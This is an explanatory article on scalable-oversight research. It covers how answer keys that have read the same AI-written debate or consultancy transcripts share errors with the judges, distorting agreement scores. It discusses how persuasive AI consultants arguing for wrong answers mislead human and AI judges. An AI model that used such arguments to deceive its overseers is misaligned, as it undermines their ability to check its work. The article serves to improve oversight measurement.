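# Shared errors when answer-key writers and judges read the same AI-generated arguments

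## How judges are scored when the answer key may be wrong

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a typical experiment, an AI system writes arguments about a question, and a person or a weaker AI model, the *judge*, reads them and picks an answer. The text of the arguments on one question is the *transcript*. Researchers score the judge against an *answer key*, which experts (the *key writers*) write or check. The result is an *agreement score*, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the key. It can differ from the judge's true accuracy because experts make mistakes. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new diagnostic test against an older test that also errs, which they call the *reference standard*. Most of the statistical methods below come from them.

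### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The hope is that a falsehood is hard to defend against an opponent able to expose it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 a pair of statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. One copy defended the true statement and the other defended the false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words and could not see what its opponent was writing in the same turn. A human judge with no expertise in the subject picked a statement, read the transcript, and picked again. The share of correct picks rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

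In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. Carro and colleagues' human judges scored about that, with 51.25% before the consultancy and 48.75% after it. Other experimenters let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, which is called *open consultancy*. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) analysed their data this way in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the consultant had the right answer on 88%, 84% or 71% of questions, depending on the type of task.

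All these experimenters score judges against labels that came with the questions or that they wrote themselves, and such labels are often poor. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) surveyed benchmarks and found most of them either too easy for current models or noisily labelled, so they used programming problems and grid puzzles that a computer can check. Other answer keys depend on experts, who may be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reports that experts reading dental X-rays found only 16% to 38% of the disease that tissue examination of cadavers revealed. An AI system that matched those experts perfectly would miss the same cases and still get a perfect score.

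### Accepting good advice, rejecting bad advice

A judge in a consultancy can reject correct advice or accept wrong advice. These are different failings, and medical testing has separate measures for them. Where a doctor would write "the patient has the disease", put "the consultant's answer is correct". Then:

- *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that the judge accepts the advice when it is correct.
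- *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that the judge rejects the advice when it is wrong.
- *Prevalence* (π) is the share of questions on which the advice is correct.

The judge's overall accuracy is the weighted average π·Se + (1 − π)·Sp.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gives some idea of real values for prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. Each of 192 participants answered four hard two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, a now-outdated model. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and chose the questions so that its original answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four, which made prevalence 0.75. Participants were right 71% of the time overall, and on the 192 questions where the model's original answer was wrong they were right 72 times. Specificity was therefore about 0.38, and the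 overall figure implies a sensitivity of about 0.82. The specificity estimate is probably too high, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer when participants questioned it, so those participants had no bad advice to reject.

A participant who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. That is higher than the real participants scored, even though this participant would have done no oversight. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, instead of plain accuracy. Kenton and colleagues split judge accuracy by whether the consultant was right, which is equivalent to reporting sensitivity and specificity. In open consultancy, their AI judges scored high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong.

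Debates are simpler in this respect, because the judge chooses between option A and option B instead of accepting or rejecting a single adviser. The class becomes "option A is correct", sensitivity becomes the rate of picking A when A is right, and specificity becomes the rate of picking B when B is right. If the experimenters shuffle the positions, A is right half of the time, so π is ½. If the judge is also equally good at recognising a correct A and a correct B ("symmetric errors"), sensitivity and specificity are equal, and the judge has one accuracy, aJ. The key likewise has one accuracy, aE, where E stands for the experts who wrote it.

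### What an imperfect key does to the score

Suppose for now that the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's. On a two-option question the judge matches the key when both are right. The judge also matches it when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to land on. So

agreement = aJ·aE + (1 − aJ)(1 − aE).

Take a judge who is right 75% of the time and a key that is right on 90% of questions. Out of 1,000 questions one expects:

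| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 675 | 75 |
| Judge wrong | 225 | 25 |

The judge and the key match on 675 + 25 = 700 of the 1,000 questions, so the agreement score is 0.70. That is five points below the judge's actual accuracy, because the judge loses credit for 75 questions they answered correctly where the key was wrong, and gains credit for 25 on which both made the same mistake.

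A little algebra turns the formula into something easier to reason with:

agreement − ½ = (2aE − 1)(aJ − ½).

With a 90% key the factor 2aE − 1 is 0.8, so the judge's measured margin over guessing is four fifths of the true margin. Differences between protocols shrink by the same factor. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, human judges scored 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. If the key had been only 90% accurate, with errors independent of the judges', the true gap would have been 12.6 points instead of 10.1. Independent errors in the key thus make a better-than-chance judge look worse and a real advantage of one protocol over another look smaller, but they cannot create the appearance of an advantage where none exists.

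The errors may not be quite symmetric. Kenton and colleagues found that their AI judges often favoured one answer position, more so in debate than in other protocols. If only the judge does this, the formula still holds, with aJ as the average of the judge's rates for the two positions. If the key writer favours the same position, agreement rises slightly. With the judge's rates at aJ ± d and the key's at aE ± e, it rises by 2de, or half a percentage point when d and e are both 0.05. Shuffling the options separately for the judge and the key writer removes this increase.

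Errors in the answer key distort scores more when the share of true positives is far from one half. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive. The classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the reference standard's are both 0.9, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 740 cases, as the formula predicts. But the reference standard marks 180 cases as positive, and half of those are really negative. The classifier marks only 90 of the 180 as positive, so its apparent sensitivity is 0.5 instead of the true 0.8. Its apparent specificity is 0.79, which is almost correct.

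The reverse of this example is an open consultancy in which the consultant is right 90% of the time. Wrong advice is now the rare class, and half of the answers that the key marks as wrong are in fact correct. A judge who rejects 80% of wrong advice would appear to reject 50%. Oversight researchers care most about whether judges can catch the occasional error of a mostly reliable system, and this is the skill whose measurement an imperfect key distorts most.

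### Undoing the error when the key's accuracy is known

If somebody has measured the key's accuracy separately, one can solve the agreement formula for the judge:

aJ = (agreement − (1 − aE)) / (2aE − 1).

With agreement 0.70 and aE = 0.90 this is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, the value we started from.

The version for unequal sensitivity and specificity is due to Staquet and colleagues, who published it in 1981. Let N be the number of questions, g the number on which the judge accepts the advice, e the number on which the advice is correct according to the key, and b the number on which the judge accepts advice that is wrong according to the key. The judge's corrected sensitivity is then

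(g·SpE − b) / (N(SpE − 1) + e),

where SpE is the specificity of the key. In the 1,000-case example g is 260, e is 180 and b is 170, which gives (234 − 170)/(180 − 100) = 0.8, as it should. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested this correction on simulated data and found it accurate as long as errors were independent and prevalence stayed between about 0.1 and 0.9.

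The estimate of the judge's accuracy is only as good as the estimate of the key's accuracy. If the key is 90% accurate but the experimenters believe it is 95% accurate, they will estimate the judge's accuracy at 0.72. If they believe the key is 85% accurate, they will estimate 0.79.

The correction can also produce impossible values. Corrected accuracy comes out above 1 whenever the judge agrees with the key more often than the key is right. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found this in real data on tooth decay, where the method gave a sensitivity of 1.09 for one device and, in another data set, a prevalence of 1.2. They warn against taking such a result as proof that the two tests make the same mistakes, because impossible values also occur when the tests are independent.

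### Latent class models, for when nobody knows the key's accuracy

Usually nobody has measured how accurate the answer key is. A *latent class model* treats the true answer as unobserved ("latent") and the key as one more fallible rater, then estimates every rater's accuracy from the pattern of their answers. The only data it needs are several raters' answers to the same questions.

For two-option questions with symmetric errors, we can calculate the accuracy of the judge, the key and a third rater from how often they agree, without knowing any true answers. A rater with accuracy a has margin m = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. By the agreement formula, 2 × agreement − 1 for any two raters is the product of their margins. If the judge and key agree on 70% of questions, the judge and third rater on 65%, and the key and third rater on 74%, the three products are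 0.40, 0.30 and 0.48. The judge's margin is then √(0.40 × 0.30 / 0.48) = 0.5, so the judge's accuracy is 0.75. The same method gives an accuracy of 0.90 for the key and 0.80 for the third rater.

The general model allows unequal sensitivity and specificity and any prevalence. Let tⱼ be 1 if rater j answers "A" (or "the advice is correct") and 0 otherwise. The probability of one particular pattern of answers to a question is

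P(t₁, t₂, …) = π · ∏ⱼ Seⱼ^(tⱼ) (1 − Seⱼ)^(1 − tⱼ) + (1 − π) · ∏ⱼ Spⱼ^(1 − tⱼ) (1 − Spⱼ)^(tⱼ).

The part before the plus sign covers questions where the truth is "A", with a factor of Seⱼ for each rater who answered "A" and 1 − Seⱼ for each who did not. The part after it does the same for questions where the truth is "B", using Spⱼ. Multiplying P over all questions gives the likelihood of the whole data set, and fitting the model means finding the values of π, Seⱼ and Spⱼ that make the data probable, with or without prior information about them. Two raters are too few because the model then has five unknowns, while the shares of the four possible answer patterns supply only three independent numbers. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers.

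However many raters there are, the model fits the data equally well if the two class labels are swapped and every accurate rater becomes equally inaccurate (the negative square root in the example above). Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) rule out the swapped solution in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* by requiring Seⱼ ≥ 1 − Spⱼ, meaning that no rater does worse than chance.

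### Conditional independence

The products in that likelihood are valid only if the raters' errors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once the true answer is given, one rater's error doesn't help predict another's. Raters may still agree often, since accurate raters are usually both right, but they can't be wrong on the same questions more often than their separate error rates predict. Statisticians measure this excess as an *error covariance*.

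The simple correction depends just as much on the assumption that judge and key err independently. The term aJ·aE equals the probability that both are right only under that assumption, which also gives the table's 25 shared mistakes (0.25 × 0.10 × 1,000). If judge and key err together more often than that, their agreement score rises and the correction overstates the judge's accuracy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated such dependence and found that every correction they tried performed poorly unless the covariance was close to zero. A review of the field, *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, makes correction conditional on reliable information about how often errors occur and how they correlate.

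Medical tests often violate the assumption that tests err independently. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) give two reasons: severe cases are easy for every test to detect, and some tests work by the same mechanism. They simulated four blood tests that tended to miss the same patients and a culture test that erred independently of them. When they fitted the basic latent class model, its 95% intervals for the culture test's specificity contained the true value, 0.99, only 8% of the time. The model's estimates were too low because the blood tests' agreement counted as evidence about the truth, so the culture test's disagreements with them counted against it.

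Keddie and colleagues still think it is much better to wrongly assume that tests' errors are independent than to treat an imperfect reference standard as perfect, and their simulations support this. But in those simulations, the other tests shared errors with each other and not with the reference standard. In an oversight experiment where the key writers have read the judge's transcript, the dependence is between the judge and the key, which is the worst place for it.

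## How one transcript makes a judge and a key writer wrong together

A judge and a key writer who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake, because both may have read the same bad argument. A diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences shows when this can happen. One arrow runs from the true answer to the transcript, since a debater defending the truth usually has better material to work with, and another runs from the transcript to the judge. A third runs from the true answer to the key, because the key writer can draw on what experts already know or can look up. These three arrows are the whole diagram for a blind key writer, who has not read the transcript. For an exposed key writer, who has read it, a fourth arrow runs from the transcript to the key.

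Statisticians call such a diagram a *Bayesian network*. Under its *Parental Markov Condition*, once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can help you predict it better. Flu causes both a sore throat and a fever, so a patient with a sore throat is more likely to have a fever. Among patients known to have flu, though, a sore throat doesn't make a fever any more or less likely.

In this diagram, the true answer is the only direct cause of a blind key writer's answer. Given the true answer, the key writer's errors are therefore independent of the judge's, as the corrections require. An exposed key writer's answer is also directly affected by the transcript. If we know the truth but not how good the transcript was, a wrong verdict from the judge makes it more likely that the transcript was bad, and so more likely that the key is wrong too.

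The diagram leaves out the question's difficulty, which can mislead the judge and the key writer separately. Blinding the key writer removes only the arrow from the transcript, so the key writer's errors may still correlate with the judge's, just as different medical tests tend to miss the same mild cases.

### Juries that share their evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, used this kind of diagram to criticise Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result about voting. Under this theorem, if each juror votes correctly with the same probability, above one half, and jurors' errors are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the jury grows. Independence would make sense if each juror had a separate item of evidence about the crime, but real jurors all see the same evidence, and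 the law forbids them to use any other. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, adding a thousand jurors won't help, because they will all see the same hair.

Dietrich and List illustrate the dependence between jurors' votes with an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent given the defendant's guilt, as Condorcet assumed, the first ten would not help predict the eleventh.

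In the model, the truth X influences a body of evidence E, and E influences the votes. Votes are independent given E, but not given X alone. Each body of evidence e has an *ideal vote* f(e), the vote of someone who interprets the evidence as well as possible without knowing the truth. Each juror matches the ideal vote with probability above one half, and this probability may be higher for clear evidence than for confusing evidence. Evidence is misleading when the ideal vote is wrong.

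Under the theorem, as the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal vote converges to 1, and the probability that the majority is right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. This is because, once the evidence e is fixed, the votes are independent and lean towards the ideal vote f(e), so a large enough jury will almost certainly settle on f(e), whether or not it is true.

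Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases and each juror matches the ideal vote 80% of the time. A single juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A majority of eleven is right 89% of the time, whereas eleven independent jurors with the same individual accuracy would reach 96%. No jury, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, even a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury would leave a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent.

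Key writers who have read the same transcript are like jurors who have seen the same courtroom evidence. To the extent that they rely on the transcript, adding more of them brings the key closer to the best reading of the transcript, which may not be the truth. This can happen even if some read it less carefully than others. *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the model, allows for jurors who miss part of the evidence, such as a smile on the defendant's face, as long as whatever they do use comes from the common pool.

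The analogy between key writers and Dietrich and List's jurors is imperfect in two ways. Key writers have knowledge of their own, which the jurors lack, so the limit on a jury's accuracy is too low for experts who check things independently. But the assumption that each juror is more likely than not to interpret any evidence correctly may not hold when an AI system has written the evidence to persuade. An ideal reader might spot a flaw in an argument that most actual readers miss, and a large panel would then converge on the wrong answer even though the transcript is not misleading in Dietrich and List's sense.

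There is some reason to worry that one transcript can mislead both a judge and a key writer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) selected consultants' arguments for how well they persuaded a judge. With more selection, consultants defending wrong answers gained more persuasiveness than those defending right ones, and the accuracy of the GPT-4-Turbo judge fell. In debate, the same kind of selection raised accuracy. The danger is therefore probably greater in consultancy, where nobody argues back, than in debate.

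### How large the error covariance is

For one judge and one key writer, two kinds of transcript are enough to calculate the error covariance. Let a share m of transcripts be misleading, meaning that they raise their readers' error rates. The judge errs at rate j₀ on ordinary transcripts and j₁ on misleading ones, and the key writer at rates k₀ and k₁. Suppose that these rates and m are the same whichever answer is true, and that judge and key writer err independently once we fix the kind of transcript. Then

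P(both wrong) = (1 − m)·j₀k₀ + m·j₁k₁.

If their errors were independent overall, this probability would equal the product of their overall error rates:

[(1 − m)·j₀ + m·j₁] × [(1 − m)·k₀ + m·k₁].

The covariance is the first expression minus the second. Multiplying out, every term has a factor m(1 − m), and what remains is

covariance = m(1 − m) × (j₁ − j₀) × (k₁ − k₀).

In words, it is m(1 − m) times the rise in the judge's error rate times the rise in the key writer's.

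 The following numbers are illustrative and keep the overall accuracies of the earlier example, 75% for the judge and 90% for the key. One transcript in ten is misleading (m = 0.1). The judge's error rate is 0.18 on ordinary transcripts and 0.88 on misleading ones. The key writer's is 0.02 and 0.82. Out of 1,000 questions one expects:

| | 900 ordinary transcripts | 100 misleading transcripts | All 1,000 |
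|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrong | 162 | 88 | 250 |
| Key wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 72 | 75 |

The overall error rates are still 0.25 and 0.10, but the judge and key now share 75 mistakes per 1,000 questions instead of 25. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.0504, which corresponds to about 50 extra shared mistakes, each counted as agreement.

An error rate of 0.82 is extreme for an expert. If misleading transcripts raised the key writer's error rate only from 0.02 to 0.22, the covariance would fall to 0.0126. The key would then be wrong on 40 questions, and the judge would share 23 of those mistakes, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. The judge's rate of 0.88 seems more plausible. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a protocol in which two AI consultants start from different answers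 and may change their minds as they talk. Sometimes both settle on the wrong answer, which the paper calls an *agreement trap*. Its mathematical model assumes that the judge then almost always accepts that answer, because neither consultant is arguing against it.

Under this formula, the transcript adds no covariance when the key writer is blind to it. The key writer's error rate then doesn't depend on the transcript, so k₁ − k₀ is zero, however badly the transcript misleads the judge. The covariance is also zero when m is 1, because every transcript is then equally bad. The judge and key writer err more often, but not on the same questions in particular. The covariance can be negative if a suspicious argument misleads the judge but makes an expert key writer check more carefully.

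### Where published experiments got their keys

No published oversight experiment appears to have used an answer key written by people who had first read the judges' transcripts. In most of them, the key predates the transcripts.

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset about long texts. They kept only the questions that every annotator working without a time limit had answered correctly and rated unambiguous. Those annotators had read the story, not an AI's arguments about it. Kenton and colleagues built their nine tasks from existing question sets. They describe their design as a simplified form of *sandwiching*, in which non-experts use a model to try to match a group of experts. In the simplified form, fixed labels replace the experts.

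The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are mostly similar:

| Experiment | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Factual status of COVID-19 and climate claims, the latter from the Climate-Fever dataset |
| Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation bias*, second study | Questions that experts wrote, or adapted from specialist materials, with answers that experts verified |
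| Carro and colleagues | 100 pairs of true and false statements that the researchers wrote and then gave to the debaters |
| Jiang and colleagues | Labels of three existing sets of expert-level questions |
| Elasky and colleagues | Program tests and hidden target grids |

Exposure is easiest to imagine in the second study in *Confirmation bias*, where experts both verified answers and rated the research guidelines that GPT-4 had written for some participants. An expert who rated the guidelines first would have verified the answer with the AI's suggestions in mind.

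A language model generated the test cases for the programming problems in one of Elasky and colleagues' answer keys. This could produce shared errors even without exposure to the debate, if the model that wrote the tests and the model that wrote the program overlook the same unusual input.

### How a transcript can reach the key

A transcript can influence the answer key when experts validate answers after reading AI output, or when someone revises the key after an AI system objects to it. The same can happen when expert readers of the transcripts serve as the reference, or when researchers pool the verdicts of several judges who read the same transcript and treat their consensus as the truth. All four cases have close parallels in recent work, mostly on AI benchmarks, which supply many of the keys that oversight researchers use.

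The nearest case to an exposed key in oversight research is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of question sets built for oversight experiments. For one set, the researchers picked 319 medical exam questions. A version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them wrongly, according to the official key. Two clinicians answered each question without seeing the key, but they had the model's long answer, which they also had to evaluate.

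Recchia and colleagues kept the official key but used the clinicians' answers to decide which questions to count. They marked the 222 questions on which at least one clinician matched the key as reliable and reported results only for those. They suggest that the other 97 may have been too hard, had a wrong key, or depended on differences between British and American practice. The model's argument may also have misled both clinicians on some of these questions. If so, the filter discarded some of the most misleading transcripts, and the remaining questions are easier for any judge than the full set would have been.

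There is weak evidence that the AI's answer influenced some of the clinicians. From question 150 onwards, the researchers warned them that the model did poorly on this set. One clinician, who answered all 319 questions, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after it, while agreement with the key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians, who shared the second set of answers, barely changed. Because the warning came at a fixed point and not at random, a difference between the earlier and later questions could also explain the shift.

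The same project has a better procedure for its programming questions. Annotators first judged whether a program worked and supplied test cases to support their judgement, and only then read the AI's arguments for and against it. The reviewers who corrected physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. However, they were allowed to use AI tools, so a reviewer who had not seen the old key might still have read AI arguments.

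Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) wrote questions for five AI models to attempt. Many then revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, in light of the models' replies. Later, all contributors could see the models' answers to every question, and the discussions that followed led them to fix some major errors. These changes may well have improved the key, but they also made it possible for the models' arguments to influence it. If an experimenter later uses similar models as debaters, the key may already reflect their arguments, even though its writers never saw the debates.

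Checks that start from AI disagreement also miss errors that the AIs share. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), experts solved a random 10% of the problems themselves and compared their answers with the generated key. They did the same for a sample of problems on which at least one of two strong models had disagreed with the key. The second sample is a sensible place to look for wrong keys, but only the random sample can include questions on which the key and both models make the same mistake.

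In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), a language model is given the question, the official answer and some AI responses, and decides whether the question is valid. Human experts then review its decision. In a test on 100 grade-school maths problems, 98% of the questions the model flagged as invalid were in fact invalid. But only about one of the roughly 30 invalid questions had a wrong key, and nearly all the rest were invalid because of faults in the automatic grading. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether experts would resist a persuasive but mistaken objection to a correct key.

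*EngTrace* (2025) uses fifteen engineering experts' step-by-step labels of 300 AI responses to develop and validate an automatic evaluator that reads responses of the same kind. The experts read the responses without knowing which model had written them. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.966 for final answers (κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). By Dietrich and List's argument, this shows that the experts interpreted the responses alike, but a plausible mistake could still have got past all of them. Some exposure is unavoidable, because experts can't judge whether a step is sound without reading it. They can, however, work out the final answer from the question alone.

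Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges read the same debate and then vote or deliberate. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even as the panels grew. We would expect this if a misleading transcript fooled most of the judges, but AI judges may also share weaknesses unrelated to the transcript. Human panels did better. With weighted voting, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Carro and colleagues could measure this because they had written the true answers beforehand, and a panel's majority vote would have been a poor substitute for them.

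Agreement between readers can also affect who gets to be a judge. Khan and colleagues cut their human judges from 30 to 21 based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another, to avoid selecting on the true answers. When a transcript misleads most of its readers, a rule like this counts against the few it didn't mislead.

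## Evidence that AI output changes the labels people give

A misleading transcript makes a judge and a key writer err together only if it raises both their error rates, and nobody has measured how much it raises a key writer's. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people labelled data with and without seeing an AI system's output. Most of these studies measured whether the labels moved towards the AI's output. Measuring shared errors would also have required true answers that the AI could not have influenced, and few of the studies had them.

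### Labelling with the AI's suggestions on screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, hired 410 crowdworkers to sort excerpts from recorded conversations into themes. Their main data set had 200 excerpts in which New Yorkers talked about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic, with 20 possible themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked. One group saw them as a list of suggested tags, another saw the same list marked as coming from an AI, and the third saw them as answers already highlighted on the form.

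In the control group, the majority vote included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% in the three assisted groups. Only 8% of GPT-4's themes were chosen by all five control annotators, while 28% to 38% were chosen unanimously in the assisted groups.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the key contains) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its list. Its score on the theme "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from changing the key. When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions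 from Llama 3.1, an open model, its average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The assisted annotators did not work faster than the control group, and they failed the comprehension checks about as often. The task has no right answers, so we can't tell whether the assisted labels were worse, and GPT-4 may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. But the experiment does show that five people who see the same suggestions agree more with one another, which researchers normally take as a sign of reliable labels. If one of the five were the judge and another the key writer, the judge's agreement score would rise in the same way.

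An older and much smaller experiment found a similar shift among experts, who may be harder to sway than crowdworkers. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy specialists assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each specialist labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's topics highlighted. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured as Cohen's κ (the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' κ) and written as a percentage, rose from 43.9% to 71.5%. GPT-4's precision against the experts' labels rose from 44.0% to 71.4%, and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%.

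All four specialists agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its suggestions, but the increase varied widely. One specialist's agreement rose from a κ of 0.29 to 0.84, and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62. It is hard to tell how much of this variation came from the specialists and how much from the interviews, because there were only four of each and nobody labelled the same interview twice. The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, which gives anyone paying for an answer key a reason to show them.

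An AI's text can also mislead by leaving things out. Earlier in the same project, the specialists drew up the list of topics. The two who started from GPT-4's list ended with 12 topics between them, while the two who worked unaided ended with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. Two people per group is too few to prove much, but a judge and a key writer who rely on the same transcript could both miss a consideration it omits.

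### When individual labels change and the average doesn't

GPT-4 gained in both experiments because it supplied the suggestions and was also the system being scored. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) analysed a case where different systems filled these two roles. The data come from NuCLS, a collection of breast cancer microscope images in which readers mark cell nuclei. Five readers labelled the images once without an algorithm's suggestions and once with them. Olayinka compared the readers' responses at 1,144 locations in the images with the decisions of HoVer-Net, an image-analysis program that had not produced the suggestions.

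In 5,188 cases, a reader responded to the same location both with and without suggestions. In 1,018 of these (19.62%), the reader agreed with HoVer-Net in one condition but not the other. These changes almost cancelled out, with 515 responses matching HoVer-Net only with suggestions and 503 only without, so mean agreement was nearly the same in both conditions (0.5473 with suggestions and 0.5466 without).

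The steady average is weak evidence that exposure to AI output leaves an answer key unaffected. HoVer-Net had not made the suggestions, so readers had no particular reason to move towards it. The 19.62% does not measure the effect of the suggestions, because people who label the same images twice change some answers anyway, and the analysis includes no pair of sessions under identical conditions to show how many. The conditions were not randomised, and readers did the unaided labelling first, so any effect of the suggestions is mixed up with the effect of practice. Readers also skipped more when they had suggestions, leaving 9.0% of possible responses missing, compared with 1.6% without them.

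Olayinka's simulations are more informative about how an exposed key would affect a statistical analysis. They tested two Bayesian models on eight kinds of artificial data, each of which violated the models' assumptions differently. In one kind, the dependence between the AI's decisions and the readers' answers differed between the two conditions, as it would if readers relied on the AI's output in only one of them. On these data, the models underestimated the difference in agreement between the conditions by 2.5 and 2.3 percentage points on average, and none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. In the other seven kinds, the average error was below 0.2 points.

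### The same decisions scored against two keys

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély scored the same decisions against a different answer key. In their study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once unaided and once with a classifier's help, in random order and 28 days apart. In the assisted session, they committed to a first diagnosis before seeing the classifier's verdict. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the researchers had trained the classifier on other images from it, using its labels. Students could therefore pick up the repository's labeling conventions from the classifier and then score better against the repository's labels for following it.

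A radiologist and two radiology residents made a second answer key by grading the X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions, the students' answers or one another's grades. They graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, and the other 27 as clearly one or the other.

| Answer key | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
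|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% (p = 0.002) |
| Blinded panel | 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% (p = 0.18) |

Baltay and colleagues checked whether the classifier had learned the repository's tendency to miss disease, so that students who copied it matched a wrong key, but their data did not support this explanation. The classifier matched the repository's label on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the other 22. The set could not have shown whether the classifier generally misses disease, because the researchers had picked the images so that it missed eight cases and raised seven false alarms.

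The rows differ mostly because they count different images. By the repository's labels, seeing the classifier's verdict raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 doubtful images and by 2.5 points on the 27 clear ones. Even by these labels, the gain on the clear images was not significant (p = 0.087). The classifier helped mainly by steering students towards the repository's answer on X-rays that the panel could not classify.

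The panel found disease in five images that the repository had labeled healthy. The classifier had made the same error on two of them, and the repository key scored as correct the 51 student decisions that accepted its label. The classifier had labeled the other three diseased, and the key scored as mistakes the 101 decisions that accepted that label. Replacing the key therefore removed credit for some decisions to follow the AI and restored it for a larger number.

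The panel's labels may not be more accurate than the repository's. Its members agreed poorly, with a κ of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale and 0.38 on diseased versus healthy. They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, which could reflect a stricter reading of the scale rather than errors in the repository. Of the 27 clear images, 21 showed disease, so a student who called every one diseased would have scored 77.8%. A gain of two or three points is still plausible, since a different test on the same images reached significance (p = 0.037). The students had no medical training, 17 of the 68 who enrolled missed the second session, and the researchers had deliberately made the classifier mediocre.

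### Judges who read the AI's answer and then check it

A transcript gives people reasons, which a label or probability does not. Recchia and colleagues, studying confirmation bias, asked judges how confident they were before and after interacting with the AI. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, talking to the model raised the average probability that participants gave to its original answer from 53% to 81%. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though by less. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 69% when the model was wrong and about 82% when it was right.

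Half of these participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards its original answer than the other half, and they were more accurate on questions where that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, and the two halves did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Still, the higher accuracy on those questions fits the idea that opposing arguments reduce the number of readers misled by a bad transcript.

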